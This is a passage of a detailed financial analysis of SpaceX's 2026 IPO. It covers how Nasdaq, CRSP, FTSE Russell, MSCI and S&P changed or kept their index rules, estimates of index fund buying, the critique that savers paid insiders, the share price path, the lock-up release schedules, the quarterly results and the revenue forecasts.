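Morningstar's *Big IPO Energy* (2026) describes this change as "principles-based, not event-driven". The principle is good, since investors can easily buy shares in a company with $75 billion of tradable stock, even if that is a small part of the whole. But Morningstar clearly had SpaceX in mind. When it proposed a similar change to its own indexes on February 13, Morningstar (2026) named SpaceX as an example of a company that might list with a float below 10%.

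#### FTSE Russell and MSCI

FTSE Russell announced its changes on May 26, six days after SpaceX published its registration statement. According to FTSE Russell's *Market Consultation* (2026), investors broadly supported faster entry but disagreed about lowering two 5% minimums, one for the float and one for public shareholders' votes. FTSE Russell kept both minimums but gave companies 12 months to meet them if they fell short because of lock-ups.

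SpaceX needed that extra time because buyers in the base offering held less than 1% of the votes. To hold 5% of the votes, the public would need about 3.2 billion freely tradable Class A shares, nearly six times the number in the base offering.

FTSE Russell's *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026) states that no IPO of the previous five years would have been large enough to qualify under the new rule. It estimates SpaceX's weight in the Russell 1000 at 0.11%. SpaceX listed too close to the index's regular June revision to join after five days, so FTSE Russell added it then. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Closes Up 19%* (2026) gives the dates for both Russell and MSCI.

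MSCI did not change its rules for SpaceX. It normally requires a float of at least 15%, but it says its method already allowed large companies to have less.

#### S&P

On April 30, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) proposed cutting the waiting period for joining the S&P 500 from 12 months to six. It also proposed exempting very large companies from two other rules, the 10% minimum float and the requirement to be profitable. On June 4, eight days before SpaceX's shares began trading, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) rejected all three changes. It said that companies should not get an exception for size alone and that the index already covered the market well.

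S&P's own figures support the second reason. At the end of 2025, all of the 100 largest US companies in its broadest index were also in the S&P 500. At the end of 2004, six of the 100 largest were missing, but the S&P 500 remained a standard benchmark.

The decision had little effect on demand in June. Even under the proposal, SpaceX could not have joined until mid-December, and a committee would still have had to select it. By S&P's estimates, a float of $75 billion would have given SpaceX a weight of only about 0.13%.

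SpaceX may now have to wait well beyond June 2027 to join the S&P 500. The index requires a profit in the latest quarter and over the last four quarters combined, but not in each of the four, contrary to some reports. Bloomberg's *SpaceX and Other Mega IPOs May Wait Years to Join the S&P* (2026) cites Evercore ISI analysts who did not expect a full-year profit before 2027.

S&P did relax the minimum float for its less widely followed total market indexes. A company can now join them if its float is worth at least a tenth of the full market capitalization of the 100th largest company. That minimum would have been about $11 billion at the end of 2025.

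### How many shares index funds bought

Funds do not report their purchases day by day, so estimates depend on models. Before the listing, Intropic predicted that passive funds would hold about 30% of the float within 15 days, according to Yu (2026), in *Early Inclusion of SpaceX in Major Indices Sparks Warning of 'Reflexive Loop'*. Its later study, by Pathmanathan and colleagues, estimates 27% over the first three weeks of trading. The float here includes the over-allotment shares:

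| Close of trading | Main indexes | Shares | Price | Cost | Part of the float |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 18 | CRSP | 60 million | $184.98 | $11.1 billion | 9% |
| June 26 | Russell and MSCI | 44 million | $153.00 | $6.7 billion | 7% |
| July 6 | Nasdaq-100 | 69 million | $160.42 | $11.1 billion | 11% |
| Total | | 173 million | | $28.9 billion | 27% |

Intropic's Nasdaq-100 estimate is much higher than JPMorgan's. According to Euronext, JPMorgan expected inflows of $4.3 billion, enough to buy about 27 million shares. Other figures support Intropic's estimate. Quartz (2026) reports that products with around $800 billion follow the index, and a stock column on Webull gives SpaceX's weight just after it joined as 1.25%. Together, these imply purchases of $10 billion, or about 62 million shares. JPMorgan may have counted only some of the funds.

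The June 18 estimate is harder to confirm. Funds that follow CRSP's total market index needed only about 16 million shares, so the other 44 million must have gone to funds following other indexes. CRSP has several other indexes, and FTSE's global indexes and S&P's total market indexes may have added SpaceX at about the same time.

Adding JPMorgan's figure for the Nasdaq-100 to only those 16 million shares for June 18 gives 87 million shares, or 14% of the float. This total is probably too low because it leaves out many indexes.

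Index funds own more than 30% of the float of the largest US companies, according to Pathmanathan and colleagues, so even 27% of SpaceX's float would not be an unusual holding. But it was unusual for the funds to buy so much in three weeks, mostly at the close of three trading days. Traders exchanged about $19 billion of SpaceX shares on the day the company joined the Russell indexes, almost half of that in the final minutes.

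### Did savers pay insiders?

Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, called the offering "the greatest degree of manufactured scarcity we've ever seen in an IPO". He expected index funds to need $30 billion to $50 billion of stock while few shares were available. Eric Gardner of More Perfect Union, a nonprofit newsroom, described the IPO as a "massive wealth transfer" from ordinary investors to insiders. Their case rests on five claims:

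- SpaceX deliberately kept its shares scarce.
- Index providers changed their rules so that funds had to buy early.
- The funds' buying pushed up the price.
- Savers overpaid as a result.
- Insiders received the money.

SpaceX chose to sell a small stake, but Saudi Aramco sold an even smaller one in 2019, just 1.5% of its shares. Selling less also let SpaceX's existing shareholders keep more of the company, which is an ordinary reason to limit a sale. Its advisers' talks with index providers suggest that SpaceX wanted index funds as buyers, but they don't show that it kept the float small to drive up the price.

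The evidence for the rule changes is much stronger. Nasdaq, CRSP and FTSE Russell all changed their rules in the three months before the listing, and SpaceX would not have qualified so soon otherwise. The providers could still have had a good reason, since an index that leaves out one of the country's ten largest companies is a poor measure of the market.

Galloway's explanation of how the funds' buying would raise the price has a flaw, because index funds need fewer shares when the float is small. In the earlier example, suppose index funds must buy a quarter of the float and demand from everyone else falls steadily as the price rises. With 200 million shares for sale, other investors buy only 150 million, and the price rises from $100 to $125. With 50 million for sale, they buy 37.5 million, and the price rises from $175 to about $181. The small float itself raises the price a lot, but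 the index funds add less to it. Their effect could be larger than this if demand is far less sensitive to price when few shares are available.

Index buying probably raised SpaceX's price for a while. Pathmanathan and colleagues cite a study by Murray and Sammon of earlier IPOs that joined CRSP's indexes after five trading days. These shares beat comparable IPOs by about 5 percentage points between the first day's close and their entry to the index, then lost much of that gain over the next three weeks. CRSP funds in that study needed only about 7% of the shares each company had issued. SpaceX's shares also rose shortly before each of the three index purchases and fell afterward, though other news also affected the price.

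Savers in index funds paid more than they would have if the funds had waited to buy SpaceX shares. The funds paid about $5.5 billion more than the shares would have cost at the offer price, and by early August the shares were trading below that price. Under its old rules, the Nasdaq-100 would probably not have added SpaceX until its annual revision in December.

For each saver, however, the amount was small. The New York Times calculated that a $50,000 holding in a total US market fund would at first contain about $57 of SpaceX stock, less than a tenth of what it held in Tesla. If SpaceX had become worthless, the saver would have lost 0.11% of the holding. Galloway had suggested that SpaceX might make up 4% to 6% of Nasdaq-100 and MSCI index products. In a simulation in MSCI's *What the SpaceX IPO Means for Investors* (2026), SpaceX's weight in the MSCI USA Index reached only 0.58%, even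 with a float of 25%.

People who own Nasdaq-100 funds had more exposure to SpaceX than the $57 figure suggests. At a weight of 1.25%, a $50,000 holding contained about $625 of SpaceX stock. The amount in any of these funds grows as lock-ups end and the float increases. Morningstar's *The Impact of Mega-IPOs on the CRSP Market Indexes* (2026) predicted that these later increases would affect index funds more than the first purchase.

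The $5.5 billion went to people who had bought shares in the IPO or on the exchange, including some of the individual investors whom the critics wanted to protect. SpaceX had already sold its shares at $135, and lock-ups kept existing shareholders from selling until August, so the claim that insiders received the money is the critics' weakest.

Insiders could still have benefited in two less direct ways. First, investors who expected index funds to buy may have been willing to pay more in the IPO, which would have helped SpaceX and its existing owners. Murray and Sammon found that companies heading for early index entry raised 6.2% more than their first offering terms implied, but we can't make this comparison for SpaceX because it never changed its terms. Second, when lock-ups began to end, insiders became free to sell just as the growing float required index funds to buy more shares.

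## The share price since June and the release of locked shares

SpaceX's shares closed 57% above the offer price on their third day of trading. They had fallen below it by July 24, about two weeks before the first release of locked shares. On December 4 they closed at $132.01 (Carter, 2026, *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date*), 2% below the offer price.

| 2026 | Share price | Compared with $135 |
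|---|---|---|
| June 12, opening price | $150.00 | +11% |
| June 12, first close | $160.95 | +19% |
| June 16, record close | $211.39 | +57% |
| June 18 | $184.98 | +37% |
| June 26 | $153.00 | +13% |
| July 6 | $160.42 | +19% |
| August 4 | $125.33 | −7% |
| October 20 | $147.79 | +9% |
| December 4 | $132.01 | −2% |

### The first three days

Trading opened around midday on June 12 at $150, and the price reached $176 that afternoon, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Wall Street Milestone* (2026). At the opening price, SpaceX was worth $1.96 trillion, enough to make Musk the first trillionaire (WTOP News' *SpaceX stock soars in debut and makes Elon Musk the first trillionaire*, 2026). The shares closed at $160.95, which valued the company at $2.1 trillion.

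MarketBeat's *SpaceX Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026) shows a gain of only 7.3% for the day because it starts from the opening price. Someone who got no shares in the IPO and bought as soon as trading began gained that much by the close, but was down 12% by December 4.

On Monday, June 15, the shares rose another 20%, adding $412 billion to the company's value, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX surges 20% in first full day of trading* (2026). Investors put in far less than that, because market capitalization applies the price of the few shares that trade to all 13 billion, as in the bakery example.

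SpaceX passed Amazon in market value on June 16 and was briefly worth more than Microsoft, as Global News reported in *SpaceX rockets past Amazon to become world’s 5th most valuable company* (2026). Its shares closed that day at $211.39, which valued the company at about $2.78 trillion. The shares peaked above $225 during trading, according to Brown (2026) in *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO*.

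The shares then lost 28% in seven trading days.

### What SpaceX gave up by selling at $135

The first closing price was $25.95 above the offer price. That difference comes to $14.4 billion on the 555,555,555 shares in the base offering, or $16.6 billion with the over-allotment shares. Finance researchers call this "money left on the table", because the company would have received it by selling the same shares at the closing price. At that price, $160.95, SpaceX could have raised its $75 billion by selling 466 million shares, about 90 million fewer than in the base offering. Its European prospectus allowed a price of up to $162.

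The measure is disputable because SpaceX might not have found buyers for all those shares at $160.95. That closing price came from one afternoon of trading, in which buyers competed for only the shares that IPO investors were willing to sell. British data suggest that most individual investors kept theirs.

The result also depends heavily on which closing price is used:

| Closing price | Difference from $135 | Effect on the base offering |
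|---|---|---|
| First day, $160.95 | +$25.95 | SpaceX gave up $14.4 billion |
| Record, $211.39 | +$76.39 | SpaceX gave up $42.4 billion |
| August 4, $125.33 | −$9.67 | SpaceX gained $5.4 billion |
| December 4, $132.01 | −$2.99 | SpaceX gained $1.7 billion |

Researchers prefer the first day's closing price because later prices reflect news that nobody had when the company set its price. But SpaceX's shares rose 31% in the two trading days after their first close and lost all of that in the next seven, so the first close is weak evidence of what the shares were worth. Investors ordered about three to four times the available shares at $135, so SpaceX could probably have charged somewhat more. The $14.4 billion is probably closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate of what SpaceX gave up.

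### Which shares were locked, and until when

Existing shareholders accepted different lock-ups:

| Holders | Shares | End of the lock-up |
|---|---|---|
| Most existing shareholders | About 4.7 billion | December 8, 2026, with partial releases from August |
| Musk | About 6 billion | Mid-June 2027, with no earlier releases |
| Several other shareholders | A little under 2 billion | After the results for the second quarter of 2027, with partial releases from early 2027 |

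SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, the June 3 offering document, gives a combined total of about 7.8 billion shares for the last two rows. The split between them is an estimate based on Musk's stake of about 46%.

SpaceX published the release schedule for the 4.7 billion shares in the first row as percentages. Carter puts the last release at up to 797.6 million shares. That is 17% of the group, so the group totals about 4.69 billion. Adding the 7.8 billion gives 12.5 billion, which matches the number of shares before the IPO.

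In the schedule below, the percentages apply to that total and the days are counted from June 11, when SpaceX set the IPO price. The last column includes the 639 million shares sold in the IPO but not shares that SpaceX later issued for acquisitions.

| Date | What set the date | Part of the group | Shares released | Tradable shares afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 6 | Second-quarter results | 20% | 938 million | 1.58 billion |
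| August 20 | 70 days | 7% | 328 million | 1.91 billion |
| September 9 | 90 days | 7% | 328 million | 2.23 billion |
| September 24 | 105 days | 7% | 328 million | 2.56 billion |
| October 9 | 120 days | 7% | 328 million | 2.89 billion |
| October 22 | Third-quarter results | 28% | 1,314 million | 4.20 billion |
| October 26 | 135 days, which fell on a Saturday | 7% | 328 million | 4.53 billion |
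| December 8 | 180 days | 17% | 798 million | 5.33 billion |

These are maximums, since holders can keep their shares. Securities rules also generally barred people who had held their shares for less than a year from selling them without registration until early September, when SpaceX had been a reporting company for 90 days. This may have delayed some sales, such as those by xAI's former owners, who received SpaceX shares in February.

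One release depended on the share price. If the shares had closed at $175.50 or more, 30% above the $135 offer price, on five of the ten trading days ending August 6, another 10% of the group, roughly 469 million shares, would have been unlocked a few days later. The shares had traded well above that level in mid-June, but they closed below the offer price on all ten days. The 10% stayed locked until December 8, which more than doubled the size of the last release.

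The lock-up had exceptions from the start. For example, holders could sell some shares to pay taxes on their stock awards. SpaceX had also set aside up to 28 million shares for certain employees and people its executives chose, and those shares had no lock-up.

### Did the releases sink the shares?

Many people expected the releases to push the price down. SpaceX had warned investors that sales after the lock-up, "or the perception that those sales may occur", could do this. Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) predicted selling pressure because the tradable supply would more than double on August 6. Brown warned that the supply could more than quadruple and make things "far worse". The first release raised the number of tradable shares to about two and a half times what it had been. The number did not reach four times the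 IPO total until September 24.

It was reasonable to predict a fall in August, because earlier shareholders had paid an average of $6.48 a share and even at $125 could sell for about 19 times their cost. But the release schedule had been public since before the IPO, so anyone who expected that fall had reason to sell in June or July. If enough investors sell early, the price falls before the release and need not fall again when it happens.

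The price did not follow the supply of shares in any simple way:

| Period | Locked shares released | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| June 16 to August 4 | None | −41% |
| August 4 to October 20 | Up to 2.25 billion | +18% |
| October 20 to December 4 | Up to 1.64 billion | −11% |

By far the largest fall in the share price came before the first release. Some investors may have sold in anticipation, but the price was also falling from a peak that was hard to justify, reached when few shares were available and index funds were about to buy. From August 4 through the first five releases, the shares rose 18% while the tradable supply grew to four and a half times its original size.

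The October 22 release fits the prediction much better. About 1.3 billion shares became available to sell, and the price fell about 9% that day. Fortune had warned in August that this release would be larger than the first, but its figure of roughly 900 million shares was too low.

Carter reports that about 197 million shares traded on October 22, more than twice the daily average before December 4. Even if all of them had come from the newly released block, holders would have kept at least 85% of the block that day. However, prices can fall a lot without heavy insider selling, because other investors may lower their bids when they expect more sales.

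The effect is harder to isolate because the two largest share releases before December were scheduled for the second full trading day after a quarterly report, when investors were still reacting to SpaceX's results. In October, the shares at first rose nearly 4% in after-hours trading, to about $153, according to ABC News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% as AI business grows* (2026). But Gerut notes that Starlink had added 1.6 million subscribers instead of the expected 2.29 million, and that the earnings release gave no full-year spending forecast. Some investors may have become less enthusiastic after reading the details.

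The four releases between August 20 and October 9 are a better test, because they came on fixed dates without new quarterly results. Together they freed as many shares as the October 22 release, but over seven weeks, and the price was higher on October 20 than before they began. This suggests the market could absorb the shares when they were released gradually, though good news about the business may have offset some of the selling pressure.

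Other events affected the price in November. Anthropic's IPO took in money from many investors who might otherwise have bought SpaceX shares, and gave them a more direct way to invest in AI models. But index funds needed more SpaceX shares as the float grew, which supported the price.

The October release probably did lower the price for a time, but the releases can't explain most of the decline from June's peak.

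The December 8 release takes effect after the market closes, so December 9 will be the first full day of trading with the new shares. These shares are worth about $105 billion at the December 4 price and equal more than eight days of average trading. They would increase the tradable supply by 18%, compared with increases of 147% in August and 45% on October 22.

### Results since the offering

SpaceX went from a large loss to a profit within two quarters. Its results for the whole group, in billions of dollars, were:

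| | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.69 | 7.81 | 14.6 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.94 | −0.14 | 2.79 |
| Net profit or loss | −4.28 | −0.54 | 4.40 |
| Capital expenditure | 10.11 | About 18 | 19.6 |

SpaceX's second-quarter loss was about a quarter of the $2.12 billion that analysts had expected, according to S&P Global (2026). The shares rose 9.4% on August 4 ahead of the earnings report, then fell more than 8% after it came out, according to Axios in *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). Spending may have worried investors, since the AI segment's capital expenditure was 47.5% above forecasts.

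Third-quarter revenue was 161% higher than a year earlier and about $1.7 billion above forecasts. ABC News reported that the AI segment made an operating profit of $431 million. That and the Connectivity segment's profit add up to about the company's total operating profit, so the Space segment must have roughly broken even.

The net profit of $4.4 billion overstates what these businesses earned. It was $1.6 billion higher than the operating profit, although net profit is normally lower because companies pay interest and tax. The difference must have come from sources outside ordinary operations, such as interest on SpaceX's cash, investment gains or a tax benefit, and some of it may not recur.

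SpaceX lost about $420 million over the first nine months of 2026, so it needs a fourth-quarter profit larger than that to be profitable for the year. Evercore ISI analysts did not expect an annual profit before 2027.

In the third quarter, SpaceX spent $5 billion more on equipment and buildings than it received in revenue. Gerut cites analysts' forecasts, collected by S&P Global's Visible Alpha, that this capital expenditure will be about $70 billion in 2026 and $197 billion in 2028. The analysts expect debt to reach $350 billion in 2029, 14 times the size of the June bond sale.

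### The forecast for early 2027

The midpoint of SpaceX's October revenue forecast for the first quarter of 2027 is $35 billion, 2.4 times its third-quarter revenue. Revenue would have to grow by about 55% in each of two consecutive quarters to reach that level.

In August, SpaceX had set a lower target of $100 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, according to Dolphin Research's *SpaceX (Trans)* (2026), a transcript of the second-quarter call. The annualized figure would be December's revenue multiplied by 12, so SpaceX needed about $8.3 billion that month, including revenue from Cursor. The October forecast implies an average of $11.7 billion a month in early 2027.

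The forecast comes to about $140 billion of revenue a year, but some of that may be temporary. In August, SpaceX said it had just signed another $6.7 billion of six-month cloud contracts, starting in October. They would bring in an average of about $3.4 billion a quarter, nearly a tenth of the forecast revenue, and end around March 2027 unless the customers renew. The $140 billion figure also assumes that Anthropic and Google keep renting.

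SpaceX also brought forward its target of $1 trillion in yearly revenue from 2031 to 2030. Starting from $140 billion in 2027, revenue would have to nearly double every year to reach it. The target is more than twice what Goldman Sachs projected for 2030.

In December, SpaceX shares traded slightly below the offer price, although quarterly revenue had tripled since the last results that IPO buyers saw. The offer price valued the company at 94 times its annualized first-quarter revenue. By December 4, it was valued at 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Buyers had made no gain from the revenue growth because the price they paid in June already reflected expectations of very fast growth.

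Investors are still pricing in much more growth. Carter multiplied the $140 billion by the third-quarter operating margin of 19%, which gives a yearly operating profit of about $27 billion, or $21 billion after tax. The company's market value was about 85 times that profit. A higher margin would lower the multiple, but SpaceX will record far more depreciation as its new data centers go into service.

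### Why the company was worth more with a lower share price

On December 4, SpaceX had a market capitalization of about $1.8 trillion, slightly more than at the offer price, because it had more shares:

| | Shares | Share price | Market capitalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the base offering | 13.08 billion | $135.00 | $1.77 trillion |
| With the over-allotment option | 13.16 billion | $135.00 | $1.78 trillion |
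| December 4 | About 13.6 billion | $132.01 | $1.80 trillion |

Most of the roughly 440 million shares added after the IPO probably went to the owners of Anysphere, which makes Cursor. SpaceX had agreed with its underwriters not to issue new stock for 180 days, except for acquisitions.

SpaceX's option fixed Anysphere's price at $60 billion, so the number of shares depended on SpaceX's share price just before the purchase. SpaceX would have needed to issue 284 million shares at the record close of $211.39, or 479 million at the August 4 close of $125.33. If it paid with exactly 440 million shares, the average price was about $136, though employees who exercised stock options probably account for some of the increase in the number of shares.

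The December count almost certainly leaves out the 262 million shares that SpaceX planned to issue for EchoStar's radio spectrum. If it included them, only about 180 million shares would remain for Anysphere, at a price of more than $300 each, which is higher than SpaceX's shares have ever traded.

With the June count of 13.16 billion shares, SpaceX would have been worth $1.74 trillion on December 4. The extra shares add about $58 billion, close to the price it paid for Anysphere. The purchase therefore raised SpaceX's market capitalization without making its existing shareholders richer. They own about 3% less of a company that now includes Cursor, and they benefit only if Cursor is worth more than SpaceX paid.

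Some published valuations still seem to use the older share count. ABC News put SpaceX's value at nearly $1.95 trillion on October 20, when the shares were at about $148. Based on 13.6 billion shares, the company was worth about $2 trillion.

### The shares still locked in 2027

After December 8, about 7.8 billion shares, more than half of the company, will remain locked. The holders with the longest lock-up can sell up to 20% of their locked shares after SpaceX reports its fourth-quarter results, another 10% from March 18, and more in stages until the summer. If they hold a little under 2 billion shares, the first of these releases will be less than half the size of the December 8 release.

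Musk's shares are a much larger potential supply. His 366-day lock-up ends in mid-June 2027. He cannot sell the 1.3 billion restricted shares until he earns them, which leaves about 4.7 billion he could sell, as many as all the shares released between August and December.

US securities rules limit how quickly Musk could sell. In any three months, an executive who controls a company can sell unregistered shares only up to 1% of the Class A shares outstanding or the average weekly trading volume over the previous four weeks, whichever is larger. At the recent average of 94 million shares traded a day, Musk could sell about 470 million shares every three months, a tenth of the 4.7 billion. SpaceX could remove the limit on more of his shares by registering them.

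In October, Musk promised to give one of his shares to every child in the United States in 2027. That would take about 73 million shares, fewer than are traded on an average day. People who receive locked shares as gifts must generally accept the rest of the lock-up, so children who receive them before mid-June would have to wait until then to sell.
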